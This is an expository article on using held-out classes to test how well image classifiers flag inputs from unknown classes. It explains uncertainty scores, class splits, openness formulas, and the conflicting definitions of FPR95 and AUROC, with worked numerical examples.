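# Held-out classes as out-of-distribution test data for neural-network uncertainty

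## Classifiers, uncertainty scores and inputs from unknown classes

An image classifier, today usually a neural network, assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Its developers collect labelled examples of every class on the list and adjust the network's weights until its labels mostly match those of the examples. In use, the network also receives pictures of things that are not on the list, such as a selfie uploaded to a food-recognition app. If its output includes a usable warning, a person or another system can take over. Held-out-class testing is a common way to measure how good that warning is. Researchers train the network on some of a dataset's classes (the known classes) and show it the others (the held-out classes) only at test time. Each such division of the classes is called a class split.

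### Why every input gets a known label

The last layer of a classifier for K classes produces K real numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest $p_k$, which is never below 1/K. The formula has no term for "none of these", so the network always predicts one of the K classes. Each $p_k$ estimates how likely class k is, assuming that the input belongs to one of those classes. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* calls this the closed-world assumption. For example, a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane divides a total probability of one between "cat" and "dog", and either label is wrong. Accuracy on unknown classes is therefore zero by construction, however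 good the network is, unless an additional score flags the input as suspect.

A classifier can instead use a separate sigmoid output for each class. RBC Borealis explains that these outputs do not have to sum to a fixed total, so they can all be low at once.

A softmax network often fails to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when an input fits none of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and the predicted digit got a probability of 91% on average. They attribute this to the exponential function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. There is also a geometric reason, which Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues gave in *Toward Open Set Recognition* (2013) for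 an older kind of classifier, the linear support vector machine. A plane that separates dogs from frogs and birds assigns the label "dog" to an entire half of the space, most of it empty of training examples. A raccoon that lands far out in that half is labeled "dog" because nothing limits how far the "dog" region extends.

The usual remedy is to compute an uncertainty score for each input and flag the input as unknown when the score exceeds a threshold. The score only has to be higher for unknown inputs than for known ones; it doesn't have to be a correct probability. For example, the 91% confidence that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured on noise is absurdly high, but most real digits received even higher confidence, so a threshold could still separate much of the noise from the digits.

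### In-distribution, out-of-distribution, and the kinds of shift

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark, found no formal definition in earlier work and supplied one. A distribution is OOD if some region holds nearly all of its probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Their example is a picture of a car, for a classifier trained on an animal dataset. The definition covers images together with their labels, so pictures from held-out classes are OOD even if the same people collected them with the same cameras in the same week as the training pictures, because those image-label pairs never occur among the known classes.

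Inputs can change in two ways between training and use. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes. The network should still label a blurry photograph of a dog as a dog. Under semantic shift, a new class appears, like the airplane shown to the cat-and-dog network, and none of the available labels is right. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) describe covariate shift as a change in P(X), the distribution of images, and semantic shift as a change in P(Y), the distribution of labels. They add that a change in P(Y) also changes P(X). Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift with P(X) held fixed. A new class cannot literally satisfy that definition, since adding raccoons adds new pictures as well as a new label. Holding out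 classes from one dataset therefore removes differences in camera and file format, but not every visual difference.

OOD inputs also differ in how closely they resemble the training data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, a photograph of an apple is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. Near-OOD inputs are much harder to detect. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) describes a detector built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, the detector gave a random unknown image a higher uncertainty score than a random known image 91.8% of the time when the unknown images came from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes, and 99.97% of the time when they were street-view house numbers.

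Researchers do not always draw the line between near-OOD and far-OOD data in the same way. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, near-OOD data have only a semantic shift, while far-OOD data also have an obvious covariate shift. By that definition, every held-out class is near-OOD. For ImageNet, a photograph collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, Zhang and colleagues abandoned sorting by meaning and grouped the OOD datasets by how hard they were to detect. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still groups them this way. Under this grouping, the finding that near-OOD data are harder to detect on ImageNet is true by definition.

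Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the input. A pen stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7 stays ambiguous however many digits the network trains on. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of training data, and *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes that more data can reduce it. An unknown class should raise epistemic uncertainty. For example, a printed letter B shown to a digit classifier is perfectly clear, but training on digits doesn't determine how the network should respond to it, so two networks that agree on every digit may disagree about the B.

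### Five uncertainty scores

Three common scores need only the logits of a single network. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k$, which has served as the baseline ever since. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, recommended the maximum logit, $\max_k z_k$, instead. Both numbers fall as uncertainty rises, so in practice one puts a minus sign in front of them. Softmax entropy rises with uncertainty and needs no change of sign:

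$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

If a network for cats, dogs and trucks outputs the logits (4, 2, 1), their exponentials are 54.60, 7.39 and 2.72, which sum to 64.71. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the label is "cat". The entropy is 0.143 + 0.248 + 0.133 = 0.524, against a maximum of ln 3 = 1.099 for three equally likely classes. Subtracting 3 from every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the entropy.

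| Score | Logits (4, 2, 1) | Logits (1, −1, −2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.844 | 0.844 |
| Softmax entropy | 0.524 | 0.524 |
| Maximum logit | 4 | 1 |

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the first two scores cannot tell these inputs apart, but the maximum logit can. Wang and colleagues argue that the information the softmax discards is useful, because the vector a network computes just before its logits tends to be shorter for unfamiliar images. Scores sensitive to this vector's length did best across their tests.

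Entropy mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and an ensemble offers a way to separate them. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train M networks (five by default) on the same data, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. Write $p^{(m)}$ for the output of network m and $\bar{p}$ for the average output. The ensemble's disagreement is then

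$$\text{MI} \approx H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\big(p^{(m)}\big)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty. The second is the average uncertainty of the individual networks, which represents the aleatoric part. The difference is the epistemic part, given by the mutual information (MI) between the label and the network's weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, calls this decomposition standard for OOD detection. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) interprets MI as how much uncertainty about the label would drop if one learned the weights. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the sum of divergences between each network's prediction and the average prediction, which equals M times MI.

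If one network outputs (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and another outputs (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), their average is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), with entropy 0.742. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.112, so the disagreement is 0.630. If both networks had output (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), the average and its entropy would be the same, but the disagreement would be zero. Ideally, networks would disagree as in the first case on an input from an unknown class, and share the same uncertainty as in the second on a blurred image of a cat that might be a dog. But networks can also agree on a wrong answer. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed letters to an ensemble trained on digits, agreement was highest for the letter I, which looks like a 1.

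The fifth score, from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, ignores the output probabilities and works in feature space. The features $f(x)$ of an input are the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer. One averages the features of the training images in each known class c to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and estimates a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all classes, which records how the features vary around their means. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

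$$d(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary widely. Lee and colleagues prefer features to outputs because an input can be far from all the training data but still get a high softmax probability, as the raccoon does, if it is also far from any boundary between classes. Their formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with the same covariance for every class. They show that features distributed this way would yield a softmax classifier, which makes the assumption natural, but the features of a softmax classifier need not have this form.

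All five scores measure some aspect of the network's response to an input. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that having an uncertain label or an unusual feature vector is not the same as belonging to a new class.

### Nobody has a sample of what will be new

Ordinary accuracy is easy to measure in principle, because developers can test the network on labelled examples they have set aside and rely on future inputs coming from the same source. Unknown inputs are harder to test for because representative out-of-distribution samples are usually unavailable and the number of unknown classes may be infinite, as Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) note in *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Scheirer and colleagues borrow a line modelled on Tolstoy, "each negative example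 is negative in its own way," to describe how negative examples differ from one another.

Training an extra "other" class on a collection of unknown pictures works poorly, RBC Borealis reports, because the collected outliers do not span the space of possible ones. A test set has the same weakness, because somebody had to choose what went into it. Zhang and colleagues' formal objective, the share of accepted inputs that are really OOD, depends on the probability density of the OOD data, which is unknown. In practice they test on public datasets.

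Researchers leave some classes out of training because nobody has a sample of the unknown classes a network will meet in use. The dataset already contains labelled pictures of many classes, so withholding a few makes them unknown to that network with almost no extra work. Kirchheim and colleagues call this procedure an open set simulation. They also remark that it lacks the clear theoretical justification of an ordinary test set, because nothing guarantees that the withheld classes resemble the ones that will turn up later.

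### How two research lines came to share the device

The first line, open-set recognition, starts with Scheirer and colleagues, who formalised the task of classifying known classes while rejecting inputs from classes never trained on. Only part of their evaluation used held-out classes in the present sense. For object recognition they trained on photographs from one collection, Caltech 256, and took the negative test images from another, ImageNet. For faces they stayed within one dataset: 12 people served as known classes, and up to 82 others appeared only in testing, as impostors. They also defined openness, a measure of difficulty that uses nothing but numbers of classes:

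$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

Target classes are those the system has to identify. The face test has 12 training classes, 12 target classes and 94 testing classes, which gives it an openness of 52%. Neural-network methods followed in 2016 with OpenMax, which adds an "unknown" output to a trained classifier. In 2018, Neal and colleagues set up the suite of class splits that became standard. According to Vaze and colleagues, the suite's MNIST and CIFAR-10 tests train the network on six classes and hold out the other four.

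OOD detection developed separately, starting with the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. For images, they took the unknown inputs from other datasets, such as scene photographs for a CIFAR-10 network, and this became common practice in the field. For text, they instead held out classes from the same dataset, to test whether softmax scores could detect OOD inputs that were similar to the training data. They left out 5 of 20 newsgroup subjects, and 2 of 8 and 12 of 52 subjects in two sets of Reuters news stories. In the same year, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used both kinds of test for images. They tested a digit network on letters, and they trained another network on ImageNet's dog classes and tested it on the non-dog classes, a split they took from work on a different task.

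Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection both used held-out classes early on, though for years only open-set recognition treated them as the normal test. Yang and colleagues concluded that the two fields tackle the same problem of semantic shift, but differ in benchmark tradition and in whether a method may train on extra outlier data. Wang and colleagues found that methods that did well on one field's benchmarks tended to do well on the other's, which also suggests that the problems are similar. Vaze and colleagues had wanted to keep the fields apart, with open-set recognition covering new classes and OOD detection covering every other kind of shift, and they built a benchmark of held-out ImageNet categories for that purpose. Zhang and colleagues then adopted the hard half of this benchmark as near-OOD data for ImageNet. It contains 49,000 images from 980 categories that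 are not in the standard 1,000-class training set.

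## How a held-out-class test is run and scored

Kirchheim and colleagues described held-out-class tests in a general form that covers many published variants. In their formulation, a perfect system computes

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the true class of } x & \text{if that class is known} \\ \varnothing & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where ∅ means that the system assigns no known label. A real system can fail in three ways. It can flag an image from a known class, accept an image from a held-out class, or accept an image from a known class and give it the wrong label. The most common scores ignore wrong labels and look only at the decision to flag or accept.

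### Dividing the classes and the images

Each CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 training photographs and 1,000 test photographs. In the usual test, researchers pick six classes at random as the known classes and train the network on the 30,000 training photographs from those classes. They then test it on the 6,000 test photographs from the known classes and the 4,000 from the four held-out classes. They don't use the 20,000 training photographs from the held-out classes.

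Some detectors need examples of unknown inputs before the test, so the scheme of Kirchheim and colleagues has room for them. It divides the classes into four sets. $C^{in}$ contains the known classes. $C^{out}_{train}$ contains classes that the network may train on as examples of "unknown", $C^{out}_{val}$ contains unknown classes for tuning the detector, and $C^{out}_{test}$ contains the classes that appear only in the final test. The scheme also divides the images into a training, a validation and a test portion. Together, the two divisions produce six subsets of the data:

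| Stage | Images from known classes | Images from unknown classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Always needed | Empty unless the method trains on examples of unknown inputs |
| Validation | Empty if nobody stops training early or tunes settings | Empty unless the method needs unknown inputs for tuning |
| Test | Always needed | Always needed |

The three sets of unknown classes must not overlap. If a network trains on frogs as examples of unknown things and is then tested on more frogs, the result mostly measures how well it recognises frogs. With ten classes, a researcher could keep six as known, train on one as "unknown", tune on another and hold out the last two for the test.

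A detector based on the maximum softmax probability can be trained and validated without unknown images. In their experiments, Kirchheim and colleagues validated only on known images and ended training once the error on those images stopped falling. They also computed the pixel normalisation from known training images alone, so that the preprocessing carried no information about the held-out classes.

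A method can also train on substitutes for unknown images. Schlachter, Liao and Yang (2019), in *Open-Set Recognition Using Intra-Class Splitting*, give the network an extra output for "unknown" and train it only on images from known classes. They first train an ordinary classifier and collect the training images that it gets wrong or labels with the least confidence, which make up 10% of the training set for MNIST and 20% for CIFAR-10. These atypical images are the training examples for the "unknown" output.

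Validation images from unknown classes are easy to misuse. With the detector OpenGAN, they are used to choose among several trained versions. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2022) included OpenGAN in a comparison in *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition*. In their largest test against another dataset, they had no separate validation set and chose the version that did best on the test images. The OpenGAN figures from that test are therefore a best case.

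### Training, scoring and counting

The network is trained on the known classes like any classifier, with one output for each class. It then computes an uncertainty score for every image in both test sets. Papers differ in whether a high score means that an image is familiar or unfamiliar. Huang, Wang and colleagues use a score that is high for familiar images, so they flag an image when its score falls below the threshold.

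In *Class Anchor Clustering*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020) train the network so that the logits of each known class cluster tightly around a fixed centre. For a test image, they multiply its distance from each centre by a factor that shrinks when that centre is clearly the nearest. The smallest product is the image's score, which is high for unfamiliar images. If the score exceeds the threshold, they flag the image. Otherwise, they give it the label of the class with the smallest product.

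The threshold is usually set so that the system accepts 95% of the known images. If 6,000 known test images are sorted from least to most uncertain, the threshold falls between the 5,700th and the 5,701st. The held-out images are not used to set the threshold, because a developer would not have such images when setting one for real use. Known training images are a poor substitute for new ones, because a network tends to be overconfident on images it was trained on. A threshold that accepts 95% of the training images will then flag more than 5% of new images from the same classes.

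Once the threshold is set, the researcher counts the flagged and accepted images in each test set, then repeats the procedure with a new class split and a newly trained network. Miller and colleagues, Schlachter and colleagues, and Huang, Wang and colleagues all average over five random splits in their standard tests. Results can vary a lot between splits, but each repetition requires a full training run. Huang, Wang and colleagues needed 140 hours to train one plain network on all of ImageNet. For their test with held-out ImageNet classes, they used the first 100 classes as known and the other 900 as unknown.

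### The standard configurations

The table lists the configurations in Neal and colleagues' standard suite, with two versions of openness and the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability. Huang, Wang and colleagues took the AUROC figures from earlier papers and gave none for MNIST.

| Configuration | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness, Scheirer's formula | Openness, simpler formula | AUROC of softmax baseline |
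| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | – |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.5% | 81.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% | 57.7% |

CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 are not strictly held-out-class tests. Their known classes are always the four CIFAR-10 vehicle classes (airplane, automobile, ship and truck), and their unknown classes are 10 or 50 animals chosen at random from CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image format, but a network that only learned to tell vehicles from animals would do well. TinyImageNet, a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet, is harder. Miller and colleagues point out that many of its pictures contain a lot of irrelevant background, that pictures of the same class can look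 very different, and that some classes, such as the dog breeds, are closely related.

The two openness columns come from two formulas that papers use under the same name. Miller and colleagues use the formula of Scheirer and colleagues. When the system has to identify exactly the K classes it trained on, and the test adds U unknown classes, that formula becomes

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2K}{2K + U}}$$

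Schlachter and colleagues instead follow Neal and colleagues and use

$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{K}{K + U}}$$

For six known and four unknown classes, Scheirer's formula gives $1 - \sqrt{12/16}$, or 13.4%, and the simpler one gives $1 - \sqrt{6/10}$, or 22.5%. The simpler formula always gives the higher value because it in effect counts every unknown class twice. Scheirer's formula would give 22.5% for six known and eight unknown classes. One can therefore compare openness values between papers only after checking which formula each paper used.

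Neither version of openness predicts difficulty well. SVHN and CIFAR-10 have the same openness, but the baseline's AUROC is 21 points lower on CIFAR-10. CIFAR+50 has much higher openness than CIFAR-10 but is much easier. Going from 10 unknown animal classes to 50 lowers the baseline's AUROC by only about one point. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that visual similarity between the known and unknown classes also affects how hard a test is.

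The number of unknown classes matters so little because of how the score is averaged. If every unknown class supplies the same number of test images, the overall share of missed images is the average of the shares for the individual classes. Drawing more classes from the same pool makes this average steadier but doesn't push it up or down. The same is true of AUROC. Schlachter and colleagues tested networks trained on six CIFAR-10 classes against 20, 30, 50, 100 and 200 unknown classes, and the results of all three methods they tried stayed stable, as expected.

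Openness matters more when the score depends on the mix of test images. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained on 15 CIFAR-100 classes, raised the number of unknown classes from 15 to 85, and measured accuracy over 16 possible answers (the 15 classes and "unknown"). A plain network's accuracy fell rapidly. But if all classes are equally large, the share of unknown images in such a test grows from 50% to 85%, so accuracy increasingly measures how well the network rejects unknown images. A network that is poor at this would lose accuracy even if the added classes were no harder to reject than the first 15.

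### Two error rates and two meanings of "false positive"

The false-alarm rate is the share of known-class images that the system flags as unknown. The miss rate is the share of held-out images that it accepts as known. Lowering the threshold makes the system flag more images of both kinds, which reduces the miss rate but raises the false-alarm rate. Either rate is therefore hard to interpret without the other rate or the rule used to set the threshold.

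FPR95 combines an error rate with such a rule. It is the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, but researchers disagree about which images are the positives. One group treats the known images as positive, because the system is supposed to recognise them, so a false positive is an unknown image that the system accepts. Miller and colleagues define the term this way. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) does too, defining FPR95 as the share of OOD images accepted when the system accepts 95% of in-distribution images.

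Other researchers treat the unknown images as positive, because the detector is supposed to flag them. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), a false positive is an in-distribution input that the detector flags. *MorphSNN* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention and defines FPR95 as the share of in-distribution inputs that the system wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD inputs.

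An invented example shows how far apart the two readings can be. Suppose that one network receives 6,000 known and 4,000 held-out test images:

| | Threshold accepts 95% of known images | Threshold flags 95% of held-out images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known images accepted | 5,700 | 3,300 |
| Known images flagged | 300 | 2,700 |
| Held-out images accepted | 1,600 | 200 |
| Held-out images flagged | 2,400 | 3,800 |
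| False-alarm rate | 5% | 45% |
| Miss rate | 40% | 5% |
| "FPR95" | 40% | 45% |

The network and its uncertainty scores are the same in both columns, and only the threshold differs. Under one definition, an FPR95 of 40% means that the system misses 40% of unknown images when it wrongly flags 5% of known ones. Under the other, an FPR95 of 45% means that the system wrongly flags 45% of known images when it catches 95% of unknown ones. Both figures are useful, but readers can't tell from the name which one a paper reports. From here on, FPR95 means the miss rate when the system accepts 95% of known images.

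A paper's definition of a measure may not match the numbers it reports. Huang, Duan and colleagues work with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole frames. Their known data are 288 recordings of hand gestures. In a test with 1,000 unknown recordings, they report an FPR95 of 1.90% for their method. By their definition, this would be 1.90% of the 288 known recordings, or 5.47 recordings, but a single count must be a whole number. 1.90% of the 1,000 unknown recordings is exactly 19. In another test, with 914 unknown recordings, the reported 0.55% corresponds to five of them. The figures for the four other detectors in these two tests also correspond to whole numbers of unknown recordings. The published numbers are therefore almost certainly miss rates, the opposite of what the definition describes. This also fits their description of the detector, in which they set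 the threshold to accept 95% of the known training data and call that a true positive rate of 95%.

### Scores that cover all thresholds

AUROC does not require choosing a threshold. It is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which shows how the share of held-out images flagged rises with the false-alarm rate as the threshold falls. In the invented example, the curve includes the point where the system flags 5% of known images and 60% of held-out images, and the point where it flags 45% of known images and 95% of held-out images.

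The area has a simple interpretation. Pair every held-out image with every known image and count how often the held-out image has the higher uncertainty score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_{in}\, n_{out}} \sum_{i=1}^{n_{in}} \sum_{j=1}^{n_{out}} \left( \mathbf{1}[s_j > s_i] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_j = s_i] \right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of known image $i$, $s_j$ is the score of held-out image $j$, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one if the statement inside is true and zero otherwise. Ties count as half. With 6,000 known and 4,000 held-out images, there are 24 million pairs. A detector that assigns scores at random orders about half of them correctly and gets about 0.5, while one that orders every pair correctly gets 1. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling them all doesn't change the result.

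AUROC also doesn't depend on which images count as positive. Miller and colleagues plot the share of known images accepted against the share of unknown images accepted, while Paplhám and colleagues plot the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged. The two curves are mirror images with the same area under them, so the confusion about false positives doesn't affect published AUROC values.

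It does affect the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of images classed as positive that are positive, and recall is the share of all positive images that the system finds. If the held-out images are positive, the system flags 2,700 images at the first threshold in the example, of which 2,400 come from held-out classes, so precision is 88.9% and recall is 60%. At the second threshold, recall rises to 95%, but precision drops to 3,800 out of 6,500, or 58.5%. The curve plots these pairs of precision and recall as the threshold moves. Kirchheim and colleagues call the area AUPR-OUT when the unknown images are positive and AUPR-IN when the known ones are.

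Random scores give an AUPR about equal to the share of positive images in the test, not 0.5. For AUPR-OUT, that is 0.4 with 6,000 known and 4,000 held-out images. On TinyImageNet, with 20 known and 180 held-out classes of equal size, it is 0.9. A high AUPR can therefore reflect the mix of images in the test more than how well the detector works. Huang, Duan and colleagues tested the maximum softmax probability on their 288 gestures and 4,975 unknown recordings of lip movements, and it reached an AUPR-OUT of 97.9% but an AUROC of only 79.5%. Random scores would have given an AUPR-OUT of about 94.5%.

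Hebbalaguppe and colleagues also report the detection error, which is the lowest average of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at any threshold. This is the lowest achievable probability of error if known and unknown images are equally common. In the example, the two thresholds give averages of 22.5% and 25%, so the detection error is at most 22.5%. Some papers instead report detection accuracy, which is one minus the detection error. Both figures are optimistic because finding the best threshold requires knowing which test images come from unknown classes.

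### Scores that also check the label

A detector could have a perfect AUROC even if the network mislabels half of the known images the detector accepts. Miller and colleagues therefore also report the correct classification rate (CCR) at several fixed miss rates. The CCR is the share of known images that the system both accepts and labels correctly. If 5,400 of the 5,700 accepted known images in the example had the right label, the CCR would be 90% at a miss rate of 40%. Miller and colleagues recommend this score for safety-critical uses, where only performance at low miss rates matters.

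The open-set classification rate (OSCR) is the area under the curve of CCR against the miss rate. It cannot exceed AUROC, because an accepted image counts only if its label is right. On the ImageNet split with 100 known and 900 held-out classes, Huang, Wang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 91.0% but an OSCR of 77.4% for a plain network.

Schlachter and colleagues don't need a threshold, because their network has an output for "unknown". They score it by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of known images it labels correctly and the share of held-out images it rejects. A system that rejects everything gets 50%. In their tests on CIFAR-10, their method reached 71.2%, while the earlier method of Neal and colleagues, which trains on generated images as examples of "unknown", got 51.2%.

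Another score of this kind, the macro-averaged F1, treats "unknown" as one more class. For each class it takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low, and it averages the results over all classes. When Huang, Wang and colleagues apply it to ten known classes, "unknown" has a weight of one eleventh in the average, however many unknown images there are.

### Why AUROC and FPR95 can disagree

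FPR95 depends on a single point of the ROC curve, while AUROC depends on the whole curve. A detector with an FPR95 of 40% flags 60% of held-out images at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Its ROC curve must pass through this point and can never fall as the false-alarm rate rises, but it can otherwise take any shape. Two detectors with this FPR95 can therefore have AUROC values as different as 0.57 and 0.98.

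The measures can also rank two detectors in opposite orders. For example, two invented detectors might each score 20 known and 20 held-out images. Detector A scores 12 of the held-out images above every known image, but the other 8 above only 10 of the known images. Detector B scores all 20 held-out images above 18 of the known images, but below two odd ones that are perhaps badly blurred.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
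| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Miss rate when 95% of known images pass | 40% | 100% |
| False-alarm rate when 95% of held-out images are flagged | 50% | 10% |

Detector B wins 360 of the 400 pairs and A wins 320, so B has the better AUROC. But to accept 95% of the known images, a system must accept 19 of the 20, including one of the two odd ones. With detector B, this puts the threshold above the score of every held-out image, so the system misses them all. If two false alarms in 20 were allowed instead of one, it would miss none. B is far better on FPR95 in its other sense, shown in the last row, so the two meanings of FPR95 can also rank detectors in opposite orders.

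Reversals like this happen in real comparisons. Huang, Wang and colleagues trained detectors on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on photographs of plants and animals from a different dataset, iNaturalist. OpenGAN had a slightly higher AUROC than another method, ARPL, 89.3% against 88.8%. But when each accepted 95% of the known images, OpenGAN missed 68.0% of the unknown ones and ARPL only 49.4%. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues found a smaller reversal in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. The method with the best AUROC, 98.3%, had an FPR95 of 12.1%, while another with an AUROC of 98.2% had an FPR95 of 10.2%. That 0.1-point difference in AUROC may well be noise. The OpenGAN case is more convincing because its miss rate is almost 19 points higher than ARPL's.

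A method can also have a high AUROC and still miss many held-out images. On the split with 100 known and 900 held-out ImageNet classes, Huang, Wang and colleagues' own method had an AUROC of 93.7% but accepted 37.6% of the held-out images at the FPR95 threshold. Most of the pairs that make up AUROC involve known images with ordinary scores, which held-out images can easily exceed. The FPR95 threshold catches a held-out image only if it scores higher than about 95% of the known images.

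An ideal score would avoid this conflict. Paplhám and colleagues cite the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which implies that the best possible score is the probability density of the OOD data at the input divided by that of the in-distribution data. At every false-alarm rate, this score detects at least as many OOD inputs as any other, so it would match or beat every other detector on AUROC and on both versions of FPR95. Nobody knows these densities for real images, so researchers compare imperfect scores whose ROC curves can cross. When the curves cross, which detector is better depends on how many false alarms the user can accept.

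## The case for held-out classes over unrelated datasets

OOD detection researchers have mostly followed Hendrycks and Gimpel's image tests, training a network on one dataset and testing it on another. For example, they might test a CIFAR-10 network on house numbers or close-ups of textures. These pictures show new things, but they also come from different cameras and were cropped, shrunk and compressed differently. A detector could tell the two datasets apart by these differences alone. If researchers hold out some of the CIFAR-10 classes instead, both groups of test images come from the same collection and were processed the same way. A detector that responded only to image quality would then score close to chance.

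### Which changes a detector should flag

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, argued that a classifier should keep working when the camera or compression changes (covariate shift) but give a warning when the object itself is new. A test against an unrelated dataset changes both at once, so a detector can score well by responding to either. A detector that responded only to the camera would get a perfect AUROC on house numbers, but in use it would flag every picture of a known object taken with a new phone and accept every new object photographed with the old phone.

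Which differences count as semantic depends on the task. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. This is an anomaly for a network that classifies scenes, but a network that recognises objects should just recognise the bed. If it were less certain about objects in odd places, it would be biased. For object recognition, Ahmed and Courville therefore want detectors to flag new kinds of object.

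They also looked at where people would use such a detector. An app that identifies species from photographs should ask for an expert when it receives a species it wasn't trained on, and an online diagnosis tool should flag a disease that wasn't in its training data. From these cases they derived three assumptions: the anomalies that matter are semantic, they are rare but missing one is worse than raising a false alarm, and developers have no examples of them in advance. The first assumption is the most debatable. A network may well mislabel a badly blurred photograph of a dog, and a warning would then be useful even though dogs are a known class.

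### A detector that only knows pixel colours

Ahmed and Courville built a detector that cannot recognise objects, to find out how little a detector needs to pass the usual tests. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to the pixel values of CIFAR-10 images, separately for each colour channel, and scored each test image by how likely its pixels were under this model. The table gives the detector's average precision, an estimate of AUPR-OUT, on five standard tests against other datasets and on held-out CIFAR-10 classes.

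| Unknown images | Average precision |
| --- | --- |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% |
| TinyImageNet, shrunk | 99.0% |
| LSUN (scenes), cropped | 58.1% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 99.8% |
| iSUN (scenes) | 99.2% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 classes | 11.2% |

The last figure is not directly comparable with the others, because random scores would get 10% when one CIFAR-10 class in ten is held out, but 50% when known and unknown images are equally numerous. Even so, the pixel model is close to perfect on four of the five unrelated tests and barely above chance on held-out classes. It fails on the fifth unrelated test, cropped LSUN, because most of those images are patches of nearly uniform colour, and such colours are quite likely under a model of CIFAR-10 pixels. Ahmed and Courville found that another trivial measure, the amount of edges, reached about 87.5% on this test.

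Neural detectors may not work like the pixel model, but a high score on those four tests is weak evidence that they respond to objects, because the pixel model also scores high and does not represent objects.

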